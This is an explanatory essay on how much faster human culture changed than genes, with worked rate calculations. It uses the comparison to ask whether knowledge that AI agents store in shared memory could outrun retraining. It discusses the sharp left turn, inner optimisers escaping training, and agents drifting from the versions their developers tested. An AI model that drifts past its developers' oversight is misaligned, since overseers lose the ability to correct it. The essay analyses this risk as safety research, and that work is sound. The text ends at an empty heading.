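# How much faster culture moved than genes, and whether AI knowledge could outrun retraining in the same way

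## Why compare the speed of human culture with the retraining of AI?

Genetic selection changes gene frequencies across generations because carriers of some variants leave more offspring than carriers of others. Cultural transmission passes learned knowledge, skills or norms between people by any route other than genes, as when a grandmother shows a child which mushrooms to avoid or a stranger copies a recipe from a book. Both change how people behave, but at very different speeds. The generation time of a trait, the average time between receiving it and passing it on, is decades for genes and possibly minutes for culture.

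AI systems also have a slow way of changing and a fast one. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn text into more text. During training, software sets the weights by measuring how far the model's output is from a target, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The developer then usually freezes the weights and puts the model into use. Retraining means updating the weights of a system already in use, and the retraining interval is the time between these updates.

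An AI system with frozen weights can still accumulate knowledge in a knowledge store, which is anything outside the weights that keeps what AI systems learn during use, such as memory files, skill libraries, shared notes or code. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), the first post in a series on systems that keep learning after release, gives the example of text files where coding agents save insights for later sessions. The post rates this kind of learning as weak so far. Agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any individual person does, but they are still not as good at research from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice.

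Human evolution and AI development can each be described as a pair of loops. A slow outer loop builds or corrects a learner, and a fast inner loop is the learning that follows. For humans, the outer loop is natural selection and the inner loop is the brain's learning. For an AI system in use, the outer loop is training and the inner loop is the system's gathering of knowledge as it works. Culture has changed human life far faster than selection could have. If stored knowledge changed the behaviour of AI systems that much between two retrainings, training might no longer determine what those systems did.

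### The sharp left turn

The human precedent entered the AI debate as evidence for the sharp left turn, the hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will suddenly generalise widely while its alignment (the fit between what the system pursues and what its developers want) fails to keep up. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) expects that some team will eventually build a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He thinks the system will probably not have been explicitly trained for its most skilled feats.

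He uses human history as evidence for both halves of the claim, starting with capabilities. Humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for skill at rocket engineering. Brains that had evolved under quite different demands were good enough for rocketry. Humans with machines now far outperform every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

Selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the apes it produced were driven by hunger and sexual desire rather than by concern for spreading genes. Those drives spread genes well enough at the time. When humans later became able to reason about their own reproduction, they still did not eat and mate in order to spread their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks this asymmetry between competence and alignment is general. Many different training situations teach the same lessons about how to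 think accurately, so systems trained in different ways can converge on competence, but nothing comparably strong pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used early humans in the same way in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Yudkowsky and Soares used the analogy again in their 2025 book, which presents evolution as a warning about training, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

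Soares knew that people resist the comparison. One reply he reports hearing is that the invention of culture may explain human success, and that nothing already embedded in our culture could gain the same kind of advantage over us. He chose not to argue the point, but someone else did a year later.

### Pope's reply

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) grants that humans went through something like a sharp left turn, but denies that this tells us anything about AI. He thinks a peculiarity of evolution caused the human jump.

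His argument starts with an ordinary animal species. The members of a generation perform many billions of steps of learning between them over their lives, but everything they learned disappears when they die. Some of them leave more offspring than others, which slightly shifts the balance of traits across the species. On this account, only genes pass from one generation to the next, and they do not carry what the animals learned.

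The sequence is the same in humans, except that the older generation passes some of its knowledge to the younger one through culture before dying. The young therefore start with better material than their parents had. Pope compares this transfer to knowledge distillation, a machine learning technique that uses one model's output to train another.

The extra step matters so much because brains learn far faster than selection changes genes. Pope assumes two brain updates a second and a generation of twenty years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in one brain for every step of selection. As long as what each individual learned was lost at death, this difference had little effect on the long-run growth of a species' abilities. Once some of that learning survived, each generation could build on the last, and abilities began to grow at a rate closer to that of learning in the brain.

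The jump therefore did not require a sudden improvement in brains. Pope holds that the abilities of individual ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient. The abrupt change was in how much of their learning outlived them. Billions of times more optimization had gone into learning within lifetimes than into selection, but nearly all of what individuals learned was lost when they died, until culture let them pass more of it on.

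Pope's explanation may be too simple, since many other animals also pass learned behaviour to their young and nothing comparable has followed. Byrnes adds that it leaves out how people pick the good ideas and keep building on them. But it is specific about the mechanism, unlike Soares's appeal to history.

The post won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it drew a rebuttal from Zvi Mowshowitz, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, who thinks that the human case does count as evidence. Pope's answer, a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, puts the disagreement in terms of probability. How strongly the human jump supports a general tendency towards such jumps depends on this ratio:

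P(human jump, given a general tendency) ÷ P(human jump, given no such tendency)

Pope reads Soares as taking the top number to be about 1 and the bottom number to be about 0. The ratio is then huge, so the single example of human history should change our beliefs a lot. Pope puts the bottom number at about 1 too, because the bottleneck and its removal would have produced the jump with or without a general tendency. That makes the ratio about 1, so human history should not change our beliefs at all. What human history implies for AI therefore depends on whether the bottleneck explains the jump and whether AI development contains a bottleneck of the same kind.

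Pope argues that AI developers put most of their computing into one large training run. To follow evolution's pattern, they would have to launch millions of small learners, let each one learn billions of times for every adjustment to the design, and then delete them all. He cites OpenAI's account of GPT-4, which describes predicting some aspects of performance from smaller models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. He also cites a research method that, however, nested one learning loop inside another, with 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner loop. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computing.

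Developers train each new model from scratch, which looks rather like death erasing what an individual has learned. Pope anticipates this objection and replies that recovering the old effort would add little, because each leading model uses so much more computing than the one before it. If, for illustration, every model used ten times the computing of its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest one. Saving that effort would be useful, but it would not resemble the arrival of culture.

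### What a repeat would take

Pope then turns the argument around and asks what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans had one. He lists three conditions:

1. The developer deliberately creates an inner optimiser, a learning process inside the larger one, whose objective makes no mention of human values.
2. The developer gives that inner optimiser about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer one.
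3. The developer lets the inner optimiser run freely, without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer one.

Each condition has a counterpart in human evolution. The inner optimiser is the brain, and its objective is the combination of prediction and reward that drives its learning. That objective does not include the spread of genes. The billionfold difference in power corresponds to the gap between lifetime learning and selection. Evolution also cannot supervise learning as it happens. When a young person starts learning something that will reduce the number of their descendants, selection can act only afterwards, through who leaves offspring.

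Pope does not expect anybody to meet these conditions. He calls them mechanisms "which no sane AI developer would replicate", and compares replicating them to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. He considers it reckless and also a poor way to get a capable system, because dividing resources so unevenly wastes most of them. He suggests that developers who worry they have built such a system by accident check whether any part of it updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the explicit outer optimiser does.

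Pope stresses in his comment that the list covers only a sharp left turn with the same causes as the human one, not every way an AI system could end up with bad goals. He also doesn't rule out very fast progress, which he says could come about if AI systems contributed to AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. He considers the data route riskier, because models get their values largely from their data, and he concedes that it more closely resembles human cultural development. He still doubts that it would put nearly as much wasted effort to use as culture did.

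### From a historical argument to a number

Applying the three conditions to AI systems in use requires care because Soares and Pope compare training to different things. Soares compares it to natural selection, and the danger he sees is that something capable inside the model outruns it. Pope thinks training most closely resembles the brain's learning, and that selection corresponds to the modest amount of tuning developers do around a training run. If Pope is right, AI development has hardly any outer loop for an inner one to outrun.

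Knowledge stores allow another arrangement, which Pope's post gives little attention. Training is the outer loop, and the weights stay fixed for weeks or months. In the inner loop, systems work, write down what they learned and read it back later. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later post in the 2026 series on continual learning, points out that until recently a chatbot's reasoning had no effect beyond the session, because the system discarded it when the chat ended. This loss closely resembles Pope's bottleneck. A system with persistent memory can keep its conclusions, and if many copies share one memory, a conclusion that one of them reaches can influence all the others.

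That means "no sane developer would do this" no longer settles the matter by itself, though it does not show that AI systems have repeated the human jump or that they will. A developer who never decides to create a runaway inner loop might still, for ordinary commercial reasons, give AI agents better memories, let them share what they remember, and retrain them only occasionally. Oversight built around the trained model could then become less effective. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that a system whose updates have no bound can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Stephanie Chan's talk for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, adds that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same.

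Pope's conditions on objectives and supervision concern what a developer builds and how closely anyone watches it. His condition on power concerns how much AI systems can learn and pass on between two retrainings before the comparison with humans applies. This turns a dispute about prehistory into a question that one could in principle answer by calculation. A chatbot that forgets every conversation passes on nothing, however many it has. A large group of agents that write to a common store all year, with one retraining at the end, might pass on a great deal. If the analogy is sound, retraining starts to lose control over the systems somewhere between these two cases.

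The relevant quantity is a timescale ratio, the speed of the faster, learned process divided by the speed of the slower process that is supposed to shape it. The ratio is meaningless unless we specify how we measure speed. Pope alone gives two possible figures for humans, about a billion for the optimisation power in brains and about 100,000 for the advance of culture over biological evolution. The first is ten thousand times larger because it also counts learning that is lost when people die.

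## How can the two speeds be put on one scale?

A speed is an amount of change divided by a time. We can measure time in years for both genes and culture, but it is much less obvious what kind of change they have in common. In the worked examples below, human culture is faster than human genes by a factor of about 100,000 if we count the steps each process takes, about 300 if we follow a single trait, about 570 if we time the spread of something new, and anywhere from 12 to 120,000 if we count bits of information. The inputs are illustrative, and changing them can change each result a lot.

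### Counting updates

Pope's estimate that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution is a count of steps. Written out in full, it has four factors:

ratio = u × T × f × v

Here u is the number of brain updates per second, T is the length of a generation in seconds, f is the share of what people learn that culture keeps, and v is the value of one brain update relative to one generation of selection. Multiplying u by T gives Pope's 1.2 billion updates per generation. He then supposes that culture keeps 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, which leaves about 120,000 updates, a figure he rounds down.

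His arithmetic omits the factor v, which in effect sets it to 1. He would call that cautious, because he thinks the brain is probably a stronger optimizer than evolution, so each brain update probably accumulates more information than a generation of selection. But he offers no measurement, and it is easy to have the opposite intuition. A brain update takes half a second in one head and may only slightly adjust how somebody reaches for a cup, while a generation of selection combines the effects of births and deaths across a whole population over two decades. If a brain update accumulates a thousandth as much information as a generation of selection, the ratio drops from 120,000 to 120, and if it accumulates one part in 120,000, culture has no lead.

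The share that culture keeps is also a guess, and it is hard to estimate because most of what a child learns is already in the culture. A girl learning her parents' language goes through an enormous number of brain updates without making the language any richer. Only what she adds and others then keep should count as an advance. On the other hand, Pope counts the updates in one brain, while a generation contains many people who discover different things. If a thousand people made entirely separate discoveries, his figure would be a thousand times larger. In practice their discoveries overlap, and nobody knows by how much.

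These problems don't hurt Pope's argument much, since he only needs the ratio to be very large. But they make 100,000 a poor benchmark for anything else, because the factors multiply and a tenfold error in any one of them makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

### Change in a trait

Biologists usually measure evolution by how much the average size of a trait changes, such as the length of a beak, and ignore the steps in between. They have two standard units for this, and *A novel meta‐analytical approach to improve systematic review of rates and patterns* (Gorné and Díaz, 2017) traces both to proposals by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane.

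The darwin measures proportional change per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end, ln is the natural logarithm, and t is the time in millions of years. Because of the logarithm, a 10 per cent change over the same period gives the same rate for a spear point as for a longhouse. If the average spear point lengthens from 50 to 55 millimetres over 1,000 years, its length changes at about 95 darwins.

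The haldane measures change against the ordinary variety among individuals, and uses generations as its clock:

rate in haldanes = (x₂ − x₁) / (SD × g)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary around the average, and g is the number of generations. With a standard deviation of 10 millimetres and generations of 25 years, the same spear points change at 0.0125 haldanes. But spear points have no obvious generations. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) uses darwins to compare human technologies with animal bodies, partly for this reason and partly because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations.

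Both units describe how fast a trait changed without explaining the speed. For an explanation, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint, adapt the breeder's equation, a rule for predicting how a trait responds to selection:

change per unit of time = h² × S / G

The selection differential, S, is the gap between the average trait value of those who pass the trait on and the average for everybody. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences, and it determines how much of the gap reappears in the next generation. G is the generation time.

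Suppose the average jar in a region holds 10 litres, but apprentices prefer to copy potters whose jars hold 12. The gap, S, is 2 litres. If h² is 0.5, half of it carries over and the apprentices' jars average 11 litres. An increase of 1 litre per round of copying is 0.04 litres a year if a round takes 25 years, and 12 litres a year if it takes a month.

Dividing the cultural version of the equation by the genetic one gives the timescale ratio:

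ratio = (h²c / h²g) × (Sc / Sg) × (Gg / Gc)

The c or g at the end of each symbol stands for culture or genes. If heritability and the selection differential are the same for both, only the generation times differ, and 25 years divided by one month is 300.

That simplicity makes the result easy to manipulate. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) puts the cultural generation time anywhere from seconds to decades. If a genetic generation lasts 25 years, the ratio is 1 for a cultural generation of 25 years and nearly 800 million for a cultural generation of one second. People may repeat a joke within seconds of hearing it, but few people pass on a way of building houses that quickly. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* quotes Wood as saying that cultural evolution "eats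 genetic evolution for breakfast", but by his own equation, whether it does depends on which piece of culture one has in mind.

Heritability and the selection differential can also differ between culture and genes, and Waring and Wood think both can favour culture. Teachers correct their pupils' mistakes, which can make copying more faithful, and learners can choose to copy the most successful people. Waring and Wood also mention an opposite effect, which is that someone who learns from many people may end up nearer the average than someone who learns from one outstanding model.

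The equation also describes only one round of selection, so its result can't be extrapolated indefinitely. Jars that grew by 12 litres a year would soon be too heavy to lift. Real traits slow down, stop and reverse, so the measured rate depends on the length of the period studied. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, inferred a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. Over the 3.2 million years his fossils cover, the net rate was about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times lower. Comparing a decade of cultural change with a million years of genetic change would therefore make culture look much faster even if the two processes were equally fast. Perreault corrected for this and found that artefacts changed faster than animals by a factor well below 300.

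The ratio also works only for a trait that both genes and culture can shape. Jars have no genes, so the genetic side of the ratio is zero. Waring and Wood suggest human cooperation as such a trait, but admit that separating the genetic and cultural influences is difficult, if not impossible.

### Time to spread

A favourable gene variant and a useful practice both start with a few carriers and may end up with most of the population. One can simply compare how long each takes. In the simplest model of selection, the odds of carrying the variant (carriers divided by non-carriers) grow by a fixed fraction, s, every generation. If s is 0.02, carriers leave 2 per cent more offspring than others. The number of generations the variant needs to rise from a share p₀ to a share p₁ is approximately

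t = (1/s) × ln[ p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)) ]

At a share of 1 per cent there is one carrier for every 99 others, and at 50 per cent the two groups are equal, so the odds must grow 99-fold. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing it by 0.02 gives 230 generations, or about 5,700 years at 25 years each. A practice that goes from 1 to 50 per cent in ten years spreads about 570 times faster.

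If the practice follows the same S-shaped curve as the gene, only faster, the ratio is 570 between any two shares, not just between 1 and 50 per cent. The ratio depends heavily on the gene's advantage, s. With s at 0.1, the gene needs only about 1,150 years and the ratio falls to 115. With s at 0.001, it needs about 115,000 years and the ratio rises to 11,500.

The speed of spread depends on the advantage per generation divided by the length of a generation, a formula close in form to the breeder's equation. If a practice had the same 2 per cent advantage as the gene each time people passed it on, and they did so monthly, it would spread 300 times faster. The practice that takes ten years to spread is faster still, either because it has a bigger advantage in each round of copying or because the rounds are shorter.

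An advantage of timing the spread is that one can often count carriers without deciding how big a change is, but this means a slang word and a vaccine are treated alike. One can also easily choose examples that make culture look fast. Practices that spread through a country in ten years are memorable, but Perreault points out that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. The formula also starts timing when 1 per cent already carry the variant, so it leaves out the wait for a useful mutation to appear or for somebody to have the idea.

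### Information

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A child who learns from her grandmother which of twenty mushrooms are poisonous gains up to 20 bits in an afternoon. Selection can also add this kind of information, since animals that eat the wrong mushrooms leave fewer offspring. Several theorists have tried to work out how many bits it can add per generation.

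The geneticist Motoo Kimura first counted the information from selection in 1961. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) explains that he credited selection with log₂(1/p) bits when a type of organism grows from a share p of the population to all of it. For a variant that starts at 1 per cent, this is 6.6 bits. With the 2 per cent advantage used above, the variant takes about 460 generations to reach 99 per cent, so selection adds roughly one bit every 70 generations. The definition is open to dispute. The 2025 paper considers how much a randomly chosen individual's genotype reveals about which genotype is fittest. If there are only two genotypes, this cannot be more than one bit, however rare the fittest was at the start.

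Kimura put the maximum at about one bit per generation. Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If a pair has N offspring on average, his limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. With 16 offspring, of whom two survive to replace their parents, one in eight survives, which gives 3 bits. Yudkowsky used this example in a 2007 post, *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, and put mammals at around one bit per generation. He stressed that this bit is the total for the whole species, divided among all the variants under selection.

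Worden counts information in bodies and behaviour rather than in DNA. A species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed gains one bit. He concludes that the design of the human brain must have gained less than one bit per generation over the long run.

David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a long row of switches, each in a good or a bad position, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. If the switches are set at random, individuals differ from the average fitness by roughly the square root of the number of switches. If the less fit half die before breeding, the average rises by about that amount, and sexual reproduction then reshuffles the switches so that the average can rise again. With Worden's estimate of about 100 million bits for the human genome, the model would allow up to 10,000 bits per generation. Without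 sexual reproduction, it allows about one bit per generation.

Worden's main objection is that fitness is not a simple sum like this. An eye or a chemical pathway works only if its parts fit together, so one bad part can ruin many good ones. MacKay had objected that Worden's model lets genes set an organism's chance of having offspring in absolute terms, although real organisms compete. Worden thinks this makes little difference. He may be right that MacKay's model is too generous, but he grants that his own derivation is not a rigorous proof. MacKay died in 2016 and cannot reply. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* also reports that a computer simulation did not seem to agree with Worden's limit.

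Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit that rises with population size and variation in fitness. They also find that selection uses this variation most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many genes. If they are right, the genetic side of the ratio has no single speed limit.

The cultural side of the comparison has to count only the new bits that a generation adds and keeps. The grandmother's 20 bits do not count, because the village already had them. If, for example, each of Pope's 120,000 surviving updates carried one bit, a person would leave behind about as much as a plain text file of 2,500 words. That is 120,000 times what selection adds at one bit per generation, but only 12 times what it adds at 10,000 bits. The disagreement between Worden and MacKay is therefore also about v, the factor Pope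 left out. With one bit per brain update, v is 1 on Worden's view of human evolution and one ten-thousandth on MacKay's.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. The results of twenty coin tosses hold as much information as the grandmother's twenty mushrooms, but memorising the tosses would be useless.

### Carrying the measures over to AI

The change in a trait is the measure that carries over best to AI, with the gathering of stored knowledge as the fast process and retraining as the slow one. One such trait is the share of tasks in which coding agents skip a test they ought to run. The fast generation time is the average time between one agent storing a lesson and another acting on it, and the slow one is the retraining interval. For stored knowledge, S is how far the notes that agents reuse differ from the average note, and h² is how much of that difference shows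 up in the behaviour of the agents that read them. For retraining, the size of the shift in behaviour from a single retraining can replace h² × S.

The calculation that gave 300 assumes that the two sides differ only in their generation times, which is risky. Selection can only filter the variation a population already contains, whereas developers can aim retraining at a particular fault and may remove much of it at once. Comparing the two speeds therefore requires measuring both shifts over the same length of time.

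When many agents share a store of knowledge, we can measure how long a habit takes to spread by counting the agents that have picked it up. Retraining, the slower process, has no comparable gradual spread. When a developer replaces the weights behind every copy, all the copies change at once, so the relevant time is the wait for the next release.

Updates are easy to count in software, but the count is nearly meaningless without a way to compare a stored note with a change to the weights. It is also unclear what should count as one step of the slow process, since a single retraining consists of a huge number of small adjustments. Measuring in bits is similarly difficult. The size of a memory file limits how much information it can hold but doesn't show how much of that information is useful, and the limits of Kimura and Worden come from counting offspring, which has no equivalent in training.

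| Measure | Human example | Fast side in AI | Slow side in AI | Can it be carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting updates | About 100,000 | Stored notes that later agents use | Weight adjustments, or whole retrainings | Only with an exchange rate between the two |
| Change in a trait | 300 | Shift in a behaviour per round of storing and reusing notes, divided by the time a round takes | Shift in the same behaviour per retraining, divided by the retraining interval | Yes, if both shifts are measured over the same period |
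| Time to spread | About 570 | Time for a habit to reach a given share of agents | Wait until the next release reaches all copies | Partly, because new weights do not spread gradually |
| Information | 12 to 120,000 | New useful bits kept in the store | Useful bits that a retraining adds to the weights | In principle, but useful bits are hard to count |

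## How much faster has human culture changed than human genes?

The measured ratios are far below the 100,000 that Pope argues for. Over the same number of years, artefacts and other cultural products have changed roughly one to six times as fast as animal bodies, and about 40 times as fast as the body of an animal that breeds as slowly as humans do. Nearly all of this evidence compares human products with the bodies of other species, because archaeologists and biologists have measured those repeatedly. Evidence on human genes comes from ancient DNA.

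### Artefacts and animal bodies

Perreault collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature and took 503 rates for animals from existing datasets. The artefacts include arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and longhouses, and the animals include both living populations and fossils. He used only simple measurements of size, such as length or thickness, and expressed all the rates in darwins, a unit of proportional change per million years.

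On average the artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187. These averages are hard to interpret, because many of the animal rates come from fossils and cover very long intervals, which lowers the measured rates. Suppose potters widen the rims of their bowls by 2 per cent in one decade and narrow them by 1 per cent in the next. The first decade alone gives a rate of about 2,000 darwins, but the two decades together give only about 500, because the changes partly cancel out. Limits on size have a similar effect. Once an arrowhead has reached a length that works well, it tends to stay there, so the measured rate falls as the interval gets longer.

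Perreault therefore plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its interval and fitted a straight line to each group. His model also allows for the fact that some studies contributed dozens of rates and others only one. With t as the interval in millions of years, the lines are:

artefacts: ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 × ln(t)

animals: ln(rate) = −1.378 − 0.793 × ln(t)

Both lines slope downwards, but the line for animals is steeper. Reading them at the same interval gives a fair comparison, and subtracting one from the other gives a simple rule for the ratio:

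ratio ≈ 1.5 × (interval in years)^0.194

Each tenfold increase in the interval raises culture's lead by a little over half. The two rates are equal at an interval Perreault describes as approximately one month, although the figure he prints, 0.126 years, is about 46 days. Over that interval, a typical artefact and a typical animal each change by about 1 per cent. After a year, the artefact has changed by 2.2 per cent and the animal by 1.5 per cent. After 1,000 years, the artefact has changed by 42 per cent and the animal by 6 per cent.

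| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio over the same years | Ratio per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 days | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1 | 33 |
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 | 35 |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.85 | 5.7 | 42 |

The rates in the table are Perreault's, and the ratios are calculated from his rates and fitted lines. The last column is explained below.

Culture's lead grows with time because artefacts keep more of their changes. Going from one year to 1,000 years multiplies the change in artefacts by about 16 and the change in animals by about four. Perreault suggests that this difference arises partly because animals' bodies respond to food and weather within a lifetime, so some of the quick changes that biologists record may not be genetic. If so, culture outpaces genetic change over a single year by a factor of more than 1.5.

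The ratio also depends on which animals are included. Perreault repeated the analysis without the fossils, which left 283 animal rates. His coefficients then give a ratio of only 1.1 over one year but 7.7 over 1,000 years. The second figure is less certain because few studies of living animals last for centuries.

### Counting in generations

Many of the animals in these datasets breed every few months, and humans take about 20 years. Perreault therefore also calculated change per generation, using 20 years for humans and each species' own generation time for the animals. He left out the fossils again, because nobody has good generation times for them. With t in millions of years, his coefficients give

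ratio = e^(3.91 + 0.026 × ln(t))

This works out at about 35 for an interval of one year and 42 for 1,000 years, so "about 40" is a better summary than the 50 people sometimes quote from the study. The figure of 50 is e^3.91, which leaves out the rest of the formula. That is correct only for an interval of one million years, where ln(t) is zero, and none of the study's artefact series is nearly that long.

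Even 40 is a rough figure, because the numbers printed for the 0.026 estimate cannot all be right. The table lists a standard error of 0.15, nearly six times the estimate, but a P value below 0.001.

Most of the jump from 1.1 to 35 comes from the difference in generation times. To get change per generation, Perreault in effect multiplied every artefact rate by 20 years and every animal rate by the species' generation time, which was often less than a year in the shortest studies. This is a legitimate way to estimate how fast a species that bred as slowly as humans would evolve, but it assumes that slow breeders change as much in each generation as fast breeders do, which the study doesn't test.

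### Songs, novels and cars

A later study of modern culture found no clear lead over animals. Ben Lambert of Imperial College London and his colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they examined four collections:

- 17,094 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100 chart, 1960 to 2010
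- 2,210 models of car on sale in the United States from 1950 to 2010
- 2,203 novels from the United States, Ireland and England, dated 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles that appeared in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008

The researchers tracked many traits in each collection over time, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars, and grief as a theme in novels. They found that the rates of change were broadly similar to those in Darwin's finches, two kinds of moth and a snail.

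Biologists had studied these animals hoping to see them evolve within decades, and Lambert and his colleagues treat them as close to the upper limit of how fast animals evolve. Anything that keeps pace with them is therefore changing quite fast.

Modern culture changes more slowly than most people would guess. Armand Leroi, who co-wrote the study, thinks people notice changes in culture but miss how often they reverse. A musician notices that guitar rock has been scarce, brings it back and gets imitated until listeners tire of it. The charts may therefore look very different from one year to the next but change little over 50 years. The researchers, quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*, attribute the lack of long-term change to "some constraining force", which they suspect is people's taste for the familiar.

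This ratio of about 1 is not far from Perreault's 1.5, which means his artefacts changed 50 per cent faster than animals from year to year, especially since his sample consists mostly of arrowheads and pots and the other of songs and cars. Scientific American presents the two results as an apparent contradiction, but the more important disagreement is about generation time. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) reports both sides.

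Perreault objected that the animals in the new study had generations of about a year. He thought the researchers should have asked how much faster culture changes than a species with a generation time like ours. Suppose a musical trait and a moth that breeds once a year both change by 0.1 standard deviations a year. If the moth instead bred every 20 years and changed by the same amount per generation, it would change by 0.005 standard deviations a year, and the music would be changing 20 times as fast as the moth.

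Leroi defended the original comparison by treating the songs that a hit inspires as its offspring. A song takes roughly a year to write, produce and release, so a short-lived animal seems a fair comparison. But he agreed that even the slowest-changing objects in his study evolve faster than human biology does.

Leroi and Perreault agree about the data but want to answer different questions. Leroi's comparison helps show whether culture is an unusual kind of evolution. Perreault's is the right one for finding out whether human culture has outpaced human genes, because human genes cannot pass to a new generation every year.

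Both samples probably miss the fastest parts of culture. More than nine in ten of Perreault's artefact rates come from North America. A switch from stone to steel would not show up in measurements of length. Perreault also had to leave out many abrupt changes, because archaeologists often cannot tell whether people changed their tools or other people moved in. Leroi's team had no data on computers or mobile phones, which he expects would have evolved very fast compared with animals. Measuring the topics of medical articles has a similar weakness, because the treatment of heart disease can change completely while heart disease remains a common topic.

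### How fast selection has changed human genes

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people.

The main difficulty in such work is that a gene variant can become common for several reasons. Its carriers may have had more surviving children, migrants may have brought it, or it may have spread by chance. The researchers used the genetic similarity between all the individuals to predict how common each variant should have been in each population. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common across times and places by more than ancestry could explain, they counted that as evidence of selection.

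They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 per cent. Outside the HLA region, a cluster of immune genes, the strength of selection ranged from 0.43 to 4.3 per cent per generation, with a median of 0.86 per cent. If these measured values replace the 2 per cent assumed earlier in the formula for time to spread, and a generation lasts 25 years, a variant with the median advantage needs about 13,000 years to rise from 1 to 50 per cent, and one with the strongest advantage needs about 2,700 years. A practice that makes the same rise in ten years is therefore about 1,300 times faster than the median variant and about 270 times faster than the strongest. These ratios are much larger than Perreault's partly because the ten-year practice was chosen because it spread quickly, while his sample includes pots that hardly changed.

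Lactase persistence makes a fairer comparison, because there are both genetic and cultural solutions to the same problem, digesting milk. Most mammals largely stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning. Some people carry a genetic variant that lets them keep making it as adults. Others get most of the benefit by turning milk into cheese or yoghurt, which contain less of the sugar.

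Akbari and colleagues include the lactase gene among their selected sites, so its average advantage should be between 0.43 and 4.3 per cent. Dairying is roughly 9,000 years old, or 360 generations. If the variant rose from 1 per cent to 50 per cent within that time, its advantage must have been at least 1.3 per cent. The rise would then have taken between 2,700 and 9,000 years. If yoghurt-making took a century to spread as widely, culture would have been between 27 and 90 times faster. The century is a guess, but the example shows how culture can spread tens of times faster than a gene, even one under strong selection.

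Selection can also change direction. One variant of the gene TYK2, which greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. Akbari and colleagues think the diseases people faced may have changed. Selection on this variant was fairly strong in both directions, but it looks slow when measured over the whole 9,000 years because the rise and fall partly cancel out. Reversals also made change in the potters' bowls look slow.

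Most traits depend on many genes, so the researchers added up the small effects of many variants to predict a score for each person. For several traits, average scores moved by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. As a rough comparison with artefacts, if one standard deviation of some body measurement is 10 per cent of its average, the shift amounts to about 10 darwins. Perreault's line for artefacts gives about 88 darwins over the same period, roughly nine times faster. The true ratio is probably higher, because genetic scores capture only part of the variation between people and actual bodies would have changed less than the scores suggest.

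There are reasons for some caution about these estimates. Only 18 of the 38 selected sites that earlier studies had reported outside the HLA region passed the new test, and the data cover a single part of the world. Selection in a consistent direction also accounts for only about 2 per cent of the changes in gene frequency that Akbari and colleagues observed. Chance, selection that kept changing direction, and other forces produced the rest, so human gene frequencies have changed a good deal faster than they would have under steady selection alone.

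### A ratio that kept changing

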